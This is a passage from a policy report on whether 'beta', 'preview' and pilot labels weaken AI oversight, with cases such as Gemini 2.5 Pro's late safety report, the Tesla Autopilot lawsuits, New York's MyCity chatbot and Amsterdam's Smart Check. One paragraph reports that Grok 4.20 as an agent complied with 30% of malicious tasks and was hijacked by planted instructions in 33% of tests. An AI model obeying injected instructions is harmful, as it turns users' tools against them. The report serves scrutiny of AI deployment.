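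Outside investigators have not been able to establish what OpenAI knew and when. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave access to two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which include the alert of 27 June but not the warnings in May or the days when OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access, which limits how hard they can press.

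State officials can demand more. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, Alabama's has subpoenaed OpenAI, and fifteen state attorneys general have told the company to preserve evidence. Members of Congress sent a letter asking whether OpenAI knew of other cases like the one involving Hugging Face, but the company refused to answer, according to Pat Ryan, one of those members.

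## What do "preview", "beta" and "experimental" labels change?

A trial label leaves most of a company's legal duties unchanged, but it can change what the company publishes, what it promises to business customers and what users expect. Google once gave the label "experimental" as its reason for releasing a model without a safety report. In court, specific warnings have helped companies more than the labels have. People injured by a Tesla cited the software's unfinished state in court as an argument against the company.

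### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for free. It was among the most capable models then available, and Google published nothing about its safety tests. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental", according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI campaigns against the rapid development of AI.

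Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. The six-page card put off the detailed technical report until after the 2.5 models became generally available, and said that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

By 9 May Google had added those results to the card. The March model had reached an "alert threshold" for helping with cyberattacks. Google sets these thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous, which the model did not reach, but the result led Google to plan more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. People had been using the model for up to 45 days before they could read about the result.

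Critics said that Google had broken its promises. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three. At the White House in July 2023, Google promised to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It accepted a similar code from the G7 that October. In Seoul in May 2024, it promised to disclose its models' abilities and risks, and the part that governments and other outsiders played in assessing them.

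Google called the accusation "inaccurate", as Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. It said it had tested the model before release and would publish a fuller report with the final version. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested that the card was late and thin either because Google had not finished its safety tests, or because it had finished them but now withheld the results until a model was open to all its users. In the second case, the delay would be a direct effect of the label.

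In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google of a "breach of trust". They challenged its use of the label by asking it to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that testers including the UK's AI Security Institute had checked its models. However, it told *Time* that it had shared this model with the institute only after the release.

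Google has a reasonable defence on the Seoul pledge, which did not require a report on launch day. Its defence on the White House pledge is weaker, because that pledge covered public releases, and an "experimental" model that anyone can use is public.

Users could also learn little from the label about how finished the model was. In April Google began to offer developers a "preview", which mainly meant that they could pay for higher usage limits, while the free version stayed "experimental", according to Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*. In the May card, Google then used "Experimental (03-25)" for the model it had called "Preview" in the earlier card. When the Gemini app switched from one word to the other that same week, Google described the switch as just a change of names, according to Li's *Gemini app moves 2.5 Flash and Pro into ‘preview’*. If the two words were interchangeable,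 neither was a good reason to withhold a safety report.

### Does the label or the company explain late safety documents?

The table sets Gemini 2.5 Pro beside other well-known releases. It is a selection, and probably includes too many cases that caused a row.

| Model | Label | Release | Safety document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | None | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
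| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | Research preview | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | None |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | None | 14 April 2025 | None planned | No document |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | None | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
| xAI Grok 4 | None | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | Preview | 18 November 2025 | November 2025 | At most 12 days |
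| xAI Grok 4.20 | Beta | February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | At least 38 days |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | Preview | 19 February 2026 | February 2026 | At most 9 days |
| Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview | Preview, for selected users | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None |
| xAI Grok 4.5 | None | 9 July 2026 | None at launch | Unknown |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | None, but selected users first | 30 September 2026 (selected users), 13 October 2026 (public) | October 2026 | At most 31 days from first access |

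Whether and when a model is documented depends more on the company than on the label. OpenAI documented its "research preview" of GPT-4.5 on the day of release, but was more than three weeks late in documenting Deep Research, which had no trial label. It planned no report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". That is unrelated to whether a product is finished, but it served as a reason for not having a report just as well as "experimental" did for Google.

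xAI was late or silent with and without a label. Fortune reported on Grok 4's missing safety report in Nolan (2025), *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed in August. A year later the company, by then part of SpaceX, launched Grok 4.5 with no safety document, as Forkast reports. Anthropic, by contrast, gave Claude Mythos Preview a long system card on the day it announced the model.

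Google's record on publishing model cards changed while its label stayed much the same. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) each appeared in the same month that Google released the model as a preview. The criticism of 2025 may have contributed to this change, as may the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025 and make no exception for public previews.

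According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), when Gemini 2.5 Pro was released, Google published technical reports only for models that it considered past the experimental stage, and its rivals had no such rule. A company with that policy can postpone a model's report by labelling the model experimental. The label was therefore probably a cause of the delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only because of Google's policy.

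The delay at xAI shows that users can miss important safety information while they wait for a system card. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model refused almost all harmful requests in ordinary chat. When it worked as an agent, it complied with 30% of explicitly malicious tasks, and hostile instructions in the material it read hijacked it in 33% of tests. These risks would have mattered to a business that connected the beta to its email. However, the results may not describe the beta accurately, because xAI ran most of the tests on the final version.

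### Restricted access is more than a label

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two steps in 2026. On 30 September it withheld the model from the public and gave it to a small group of vetted cybersecurity defenders, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. Google said it was still using their feedback to adjust the safeguards, according to Zorz's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the public release on 13 October.

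The next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, also went to selected defenders first. They got it on 28 October (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*), and everyone else got it on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The restricted period lasted 13 days for both models.

Google let anybody use Gemini 2.5 Pro while it was labelled "experimental", but with Argon and Carbon it limited who could be harmed while it looked for faults. It also published much more. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) runs to over 90 pages and has sections on outside testing, cheating and loss of control. Google's announcement, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), came out on the day of the public release, so the public may not have had to wait for the documents.

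Restricted access has risks of its own. The defenders received a version of Argon without the usual safeguards on cyberattacks, because the safeguards would have interfered with their work. Thirteen days is also a short time to find rare faults, and a small group of experts will not use a model the way millions of ordinary people do.

### Contracts

A company that pays for a finished AI service may get a promise of reliable service and an indemnity, which means the provider defends the customer and pays the damages if a third party sues, for example over copyright in the model's output. Preview terms usually exclude both, which can be expensive for a business customer. The table compares three providers' terms as of 2025. Providers revise such terms often.

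| Provider | Warranty and service | Indemnity | Use and other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, "pre-GA offerings" | "As is", with no promised service level | Excluded | Google caps its liability at $25,000, or at the contract's usual limit if that is lower |
| Microsoft Azure, "previews" | "As is" and "with all faults", with no promised service level | None in the preview terms | Customers should not process personal data unless Microsoft says otherwise |
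| OpenAI, "beta services" | "As is", with no promise that data will be secure | Excluded | OpenAI offers the service for testing and evaluation |

("GA" stands for "general availability", the point at which a provider considers a product finished.)

If an advertising agency makes a poster with a preview model and a photographer sues the agency for copying her work, the agency pays its own lawyers. The provider might have to take over the defence if the agency had made the same poster with the same model sold as a finished service.

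The label makes less difference to consumers, because their terms promise them little even without it. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users supplied every service "as is" and capped the company's liability at $100 or the last year's fees, whichever was higher. A free ChatGPT user could therefore recover at most $100 under the contract, whether or not the service was labelled "beta", unless the law overrode the cap.

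These terms could lengthen the detection lag. A claim for compensation alerts a provider's lawyers and managers to a fault, whereas a customer with no claim may just switch to another product. But a rule against putting personal data into a preview could prevent some harm, if customers obey it. There seems to be no data on either effect.

A contract also binds only the people who accept it. The photographer never agreed to any preview terms, and a pedestrian in front of a car running beta software hasn't either.

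### When a warning protects a company in court

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

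Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another.

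Ars Technica reported after the ruling that the airline's chief information officer had described the chatbot as an "experiment" in 2023. That description did not help the airline's case, and a customer would not have known of it. Moffatt himself brought the error to the airline's attention by sending a screenshot in February 2023, about three months after the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline would update it.

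OpenAI did better in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. This was false, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

The court ruled for OpenAI partly because a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could produce false information, and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the document he had linked to. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, soon found that the answer was wrong, and never published it. The court also found that Walters had not shown negligence and had suffered no damage, so OpenAI might have won even with weaker warnings.

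OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" about five months before Riehl's conversation, but the court's reasoning depended on the specific warnings and on what Riehl knew. A warning seems to work best when it describes the exact fault that a particular reader encounters and that reader can check the output. Moffatt had no such warning, and he was asking the company about its own policy. If Riehl had believed ChatGPT and printed the story, the case would have been much harder for OpenAI.

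### Tesla's "beta" driver assistance

For years, Tesla sold cars with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that it called "beta". Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In a 2016 blog post, *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Elon Musk wrote that Tesla used the word "to decrease complacency". He said the software was not beta in the normal sense, because Tesla tested every release before customers got it. Tesla would remove the label, he said, once Autopilot was about ten times safer than the average US vehicle.

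Tesla's warnings helped it in an early trial. Justine Hsu sued after her Model S swerved into a kerb in Los Angeles while she was using Autopilot. Tesla had told drivers in the owner's manual not to use the system on city streets. A jury found for Tesla in April 2023, and jurors told Reuters that the company had warned drivers clearly and that a distracted driver was to blame.

*Benavides v. Tesla* had the opposite outcome. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected it to brake for an obstacle.

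Tesla blamed McGee, who was overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. It set compensation at $129 million and held Tesla 33% responsible, which made the company's share about $43 million. Punitive damages of $200 million brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal.

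The plaintiffs made the software's unfinished state part of their case. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways, let drivers use it elsewhere, and promoted it as better than a human driver. After the verdict, their lawyer said Tesla had turned public roads into "test tracks". A "beta" label is awkward for a company facing this argument because it amounts to admitting that the company sold software it knew was incomplete. But the jury did not explain its reasoning, so nobody can tell how much the label mattered.

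Two differences from the Hsu case probably mattered more. Hsu was the driver and had accepted Tesla's warnings, while Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had not. The second jury also heard much more about how Tesla's marketing differed from its warnings. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleading. Tesla has since stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state.

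The case also took more than six years. The delay had no obvious link to the trial label and came partly from a dispute over evidence. Tesla said it did not have data the car had recorded just before the crash. After an expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data, Tesla said it had made an honest mistake, according to the Associated Press.

US safety regulators did not treat beta software more leniently. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required manufacturers to report serious crashes involving driver assistance, whatever the manufacturer calls the software. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with "Full Self-Driving Beta" after the agency found that the software could make them drive straight on from a turn-only lane or fail to stop fully at stop signs. Tesla fixed the cars with a software update. It later replaced "Beta" in the name with "Supervised",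 which is a clearer description of what drivers have to do.

### Free and unfinished software under EU law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it harder to rely on a trial label in Europe. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

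The directive covers software that a company supplies for free as part of its business, so it covers most free previews. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes her code as a hobby is therefore unlikely to be liable, but a company that gives away a chatbot to attract customers or collect their data does not get this exemption.

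Unfinished software has no exemption once it is on the market. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the maker presented it, including any labels and instructions. A clear statement that a chatbot cannot give medical advice might therefore affect a court's decision. But according to the directive's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive also does not let companies exclude their liability by contract, so an "as is" clause would not defeat an injured person's claim.

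The maker of a conventional product can sometimes escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left the factory. A software company cannot use this defence when the defect comes from an update, or the lack of a necessary security update, that was within its control. A company that releases an unfinished product and promises to improve it later therefore remains responsible for those improvements.

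The directive could also make it faster to establish what went wrong. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. In a dispute like the one over the Tesla data, the company would therefore have a strong reason to search carefully.

Many AI harms fall outside the directive, which covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It would not cover Moffatt's wasted money or the damage to Walters's reputation. For those harms, a label's effect would still depend on contract law, defamation law and the courts of each country.

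### What users make of a label

Musk's explanation assumes that the word "beta" makes people more careful. Apparently nobody has tested this directly by giving people the same AI system with and without the word and watching what they do, though experiments have tested similar things.

Two early studies suggest that people like an imperfect system better if they expect less of it. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) gave people a tool that picked out meeting requests in emails and was right only half the time. Some people first saw a gauge showing its accuracy, examples of how it worked, or a slider to adjust it. This preparation for the tool's mistakes made them more willing to accept it.

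Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 260 people to use what they thought was an AI assistant but was really a person following the same procedure every time. The researchers described the assistant in different ways, for example as a toddler or as an experienced butler. People rated the assistant more highly after using it if its description had suggested low competence, although before trying it they were more attracted to one that sounded competent.

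These results fit the idea that a trial label reduces complaints, but neither experiment counted complaints. The stakes were also low, and people might be less forgiving of a wrong dose of medicine than of a missed meeting request.

Newer experiments measure whether warnings make people rely less on AI. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a simulated AI search engine. When its answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Doubt worded impersonally had a weaker effect. A label on the whole product is much less specific than doubt about a particular answer, because it doesn't identify which answers to check.

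A general disclaimer may make people distrust good answers as well as bad ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer, on 400 people who were given a language model's advice on logic puzzles and estimation tasks. People relied less on wrong advice, but on the whole they did not get better at telling when to rely on the model.

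The rest of a product's name may also weaken the effect of the label. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, asked more than 2,000 US drivers about driver-assistance systems, identifying each system only by its name. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Some Tesla drivers saw "Autopilot" and "beta" together, and the survey gives some reason to doubt that "beta" offset the impression "Autopilot" gave.

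There is less evidence about blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control and both made mistakes. People put more of the blame on the human. The Miami jury did the same when it assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee. A label that tells users to stay alert could strengthen this tendency by making the error look like the user's fault, and users who blame themselves are unlikely to report a defect. No experiment seems to have tested that last step.

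*A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested language models released between 2022 and 2025 on medical questions and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% to just under 1%. With fewer of these specific warnings, a user of a recent model is therefore more likely to depend on a general notice near the chat box, which is closer to a "beta" label than to the expressions of doubt that Kim and colleagues found useful.

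## Do official pilots and regulatory sandboxes reduce oversight?

Official pilots and regulatory sandboxes relax some rules, usually in exchange for limits, monitoring or a report. Oversight shrinks if nobody enforces those conditions. New York City kept a chatbot online for almost two years after journalists exposed its faults, while Amsterdam stopped a welfare algorithm about three months after a disappointing pilot.

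### What the rules give up and what they ask for

*National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes a sandbox as a supervised space where companies test products in real-world conditions before selling them. A separate authority supervises the sandbox, whereas in a pilot the public body that wants to use the system often supervises itself.

The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide at least one AI sandbox. The company and the authority agree on a plan for a limited period, and the authority can suspend testing if a serious risk can't be reduced. Article 57(12) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts the company from administrative fines for breaking the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for any damage to third parties. For example, if a hiring tool in a sandbox wrongly rejected applicants, the authority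 could not fine a company that had met these conditions, but the applicants could still sue under whatever law normally applies.

Lifting the fines might shorten the disclosure lag, since a company has less to lose by showing officials a fault. The public may not benefit, though, because the authority writes an exit report at the end but can publish it only if the company agrees.

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 gives governments until August 2027 to open a sandbox, a year longer than before, as FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update* (2026) reported from the provisional deal. The AI Office may also run an EU-wide sandbox that gives priority to smaller firms, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on national sandboxes, which Divissenko welcomes as a quiet way to simplify regulation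 from below. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) is more critical, describing the AI Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation" that makes the rules less stable.

US federal agencies have an explicit exemption for pilots, in memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires agencies to take precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm and offer people a human review. A pilot can skip these precautions on four conditions:

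- it is "of limited scale and duration";
- the agency's chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certificate centrally;
- people can opt in and out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed decision;
- the agency applies the usual precautions where practicable.

The memorandum does not specify how long a "limited" pilot can last, and it does not require success criteria or a published evaluation. It is stricter about waivers, which excuse a system from particular precautions outside a pilot. The chief AI officer must justify each waiver in writing, report it to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. (Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that this process dates from the Biden administration.) An agency that wants to avoid publicity therefore has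 a reason to call a new system a pilot, although the pilot might still appear in its annual inventory of AI uses.

The pilot exemption has mattered more since April 2026, when agencies' year to put the precautions in place ended. They must now stop using any high-impact system that lacks the precautions, unless a waiver or the exemption applies.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 two news outlets, The Markup and The City, tested it and found that it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers and told employers they could take a share of workers' tips (VICE, *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*, 2026). Both practices are illegal in the city.

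Officials knew such errors were possible before the findings came out. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, had mentioned the Air Canada chatbot case at a panel discussion and said "That can't happen to government." The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes him and a contractor who said the team had worked through concerns, but "not as a means to slow things down".

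The chatbot was still online days after the findings. Mayor Eric Adams admitted some answers were wrong but defended the chatbot as a pilot that the city would fix while people used it. He said improvements would make it the best chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business*. This is unusually direct evidence about a trial label, because the official in charge gave the system's trial status as a reason for keeping it running. He may also have had other reasons, since the city had reportedly spent nearly $600,000 on the chatbot's foundations alone and withdrawing it would have been embarrassing.

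Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams in January 2026 and announced that month that he would end the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and cited its cost of about half a million dollars while explaining how he would close a budget gap. On 30 January the city had no date for the shutdown, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), but VICE describes the chatbot as already gone.

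No business owner seems to have come forward, so the date the chatbot first harmed anyone is unclear. Counting from the launch, the detection lag was at most about five and a half months. The disclosure lag was probably close to zero, since journalists found the fault and published it. The response lag was about 22 months if measured to the decision to withdraw the chatbot, but much shorter if measured to the stronger warnings the city added soon after the findings.

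The label may not have been the main problem. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the whole MyCity project, on which the city had spent $100 million, was poorly managed. Poor management could have left the chatbot online for just as long without the label.

### Facial recognition on London's streets

Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition in public ten times. Cameras scanned passers-by, and software compared their faces with a watchlist of people the police were looking for. Fussey and Murray (2019) used outside funding to observe the last six tests for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. They sat in the control rooms, attended briefings, talked to officers on the street and read the force's legal documents.

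The software produced 42 matches that the researchers could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and lost 4 people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, and identity checks showed that 14 (64%) were the wrong person and 8 the right one. The researchers could therefore confirm 8 of the 42 matches, or 19%. The press reported that the system was wrong four times out of five, which slightly overstates the result because nobody checked the four people lost in the crowd.

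Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reports that the Met attacked the findings, although it had declined an offer to reply to a draft. The Met preferred to count false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. Both figures can be correct, because almost nobody who walks past a camera is on a watchlist. The researchers' figure is more relevant to a person whom an officer has just stopped.

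Fussey and Murray also criticised the Met for mixing research with police operations. Under research ethics, someone who avoids the cameras is declining to take part, but a police officer may find that suspicious. The Met could have started with volunteers, as Berlin had, or measured accuracy without stopping anyone, as US government tests had. It did run a test with a watchlist made up entirely of volunteers, but only after its ten public tests. Members of its evaluation team said they had learned little from the volunteer test that applied to real policing. That is a fair reason to test on the street eventually, but a weak reason to start there.

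The Met's trial plan focused on technical performance. The researchers found no clear plan for deciding whether the technology was useful to the police, so no result could have shown that it wasn't useful. The Biometrics Commissioner at the time told Parliament that the police tend to see a trial as "something you try before you use it operationally", whereas he expected a decision based on the evidence. In January 2020, six months after the report, the Met announced that it would begin using the technology regularly.

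The law developed much more slowly. During the trials the police acknowledged that there was "no specific legal framework" for the technology, according to the Greater London Authority's *Independent panel delivers report on police's use*. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The Met's current policy, adopted in September 2024, allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will appear. Officers must assess whether each use is proportionate.

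The High Court upheld this policy in April 2026. One claimant was Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the police had stopped in February 2024 after the software matched him to a picture of his brother. The *Press Summary* (High Court of Justice, 2026) says that the claimants disputed only whether the policy was clear enough, and did not argue that it was disproportionate. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) says that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The claimants planned to appeal, according to *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026).

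In November 2026 the government promised a specific law, a legal code of practice and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) supports the plan but asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. Ten years after the first test, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

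Pilots have continued in the meantime. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits fixed cameras piloted in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in about six months, and says crime there fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. It doesn't compare Croydon with similar areas without cameras, or give the number of people wrongly stopped.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

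In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications the city's investigators should examine. The city found no wrongdoing in more than half of its investigations, which can involve bank statements and home visits. Officials wanted to find more errors with fewer investigations. They trained the model on about 3,400 past cases and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out nationality, gender and age.

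They also defined fairness in advance as wrongly flagging about the same share of people in each group, such as Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model with the city's help, the city first ran the model on old applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with Western nationality. The team then changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and most of this gap disappeared.

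In summer 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model had to treat groups without bias and do better than caseworkers. It failed on both criteria, flagging more people than before and proving no better at finding faulty applications. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. In late November the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing.

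The process had flaws. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had asked the city to abandon the project in March 2022, and elected councillors heard of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, which would have allowed a direct comparison. Stopping the pilot meant returning to human screening, which the city's own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

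Publication was also incomplete. The city listed Smart Check in a public register of algorithms, but the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer and more accurate than staff. It marks the model "out of use" without mentioning the pilot's results. The details are public because journalists asked for the code and data and the city gave them much of it.

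Politics also made it easier to stop the pilot. In 2021, a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud had brought down the Dutch government. Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". A city without that history might have given the team its extra year.

### What sandboxes do for companies and customers

The best-known evidence on sandboxes is from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 for firms with new financial products. Economists led by Giulio Cornelli compared firms that entered it with similar firms that had not entered or had not yet done so. Entry raised the capital a firm attracted by about 15% over the next two years and increased its chance of raising any capital by about half.

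Capital raised is a poor measure of oversight. Investors may have invested more because the regulator's checks revealed which firms were sound, or because acceptance into the sandbox looked like an official endorsement. The political economists Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska make the second argument and call the effect "riskwashing", meaning that a sandbox can make risky products look safe. The funding results fit both explanations, so to distinguish them researchers would need to compare customers' complaints and losses at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside.

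Utah's AI programme is closer to the systems in this report. Under a 2024 law, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements that ease a company's obligations for a limited time, for example by lowering fines or allowing time to correct a breach. The company must report any harm consumers suffer. In one early case, the programme led to more regulation. After the office studied mental health chatbots, Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires them to tell users they are AI and restricts the sale of users' data.

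In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health company, could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each renewal. The agreement excludes addictive painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI acts alone.

Doctronic's main evidence beforehand was that its AI had agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That is encouraging, but the figure comes from the company and concerns a different task. Renewing a prescription safely requires noticing when a patient's health or other medicines have changed. The 250 reviews test the right task, but they would probably miss rare errors. If the AI made one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 renewals, doctors would have a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250. Patients' safety therefore depends heavily on monitoring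 after the reviews end.

### End dates, success criteria and published results

| Pilot | End date | Success criteria set beforehand | Evaluation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity chatbot | Apparently none | Apparently none | Tests by journalists | Online for about 22 more months |
| London facial recognition | Ten tests, ending in 2019 | None clear for usefulness to the police | Independent and published | Regular use from 2020 |
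| Smart Check | A few months in 2023 | Fairness, and better results than caseworkers | By the city, with data released to journalists | Stopped after about three months |

These cases differ most clearly in whether officials set success criteria beforehand. London's tests ended on time and had a critical, independent, published evaluation, but the Met had never said what result would make it give up the technology, so it could dispute the numbers and carry on. Amsterdam's officials could not easily do the same, because they had chosen the tests that their model failed. Three cases are too few to prove that the criteria made the difference, and Amsterdam's recent history also gave its officials reason to stop.

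An end date still helps because it forces somebody to decide whether to continue the pilot. Without one, Adams could keep promising improvements to the MyCity chatbot for as long as he was mayor. Publishing the results matters most when an organisation is reluctant to act on them, because outsiders can then see that it failed its own test.

M-25-21 and Article 57 both limit how long a test may last, but neither requires anyone to publish, before the test begins, what result would end it.

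## How did clinical research scandals come to light?

Official inquiries and historians have shown who knew of the harm in several medical studies, and when. In three of the four cases below, officials dealt with the harm only after journalists made it public, although colleagues had objected earlier, in one case 21 years earlier. In the fourth, a young man's death in a trial became public within 12 days.

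| Case | Start of harm | First known internal warning | Public exposure | Official action | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee, Alabama | 1932 or 1933 | November 1966 | July 1972 | November 1972: the government ends the study | A former employee, through the Associated Press |
| National Women's Hospital, Auckland | By 1969, probably earlier | June 1966 | June 1987 | June 1987: judicial inquiry | Hospital doctors, then two writers |
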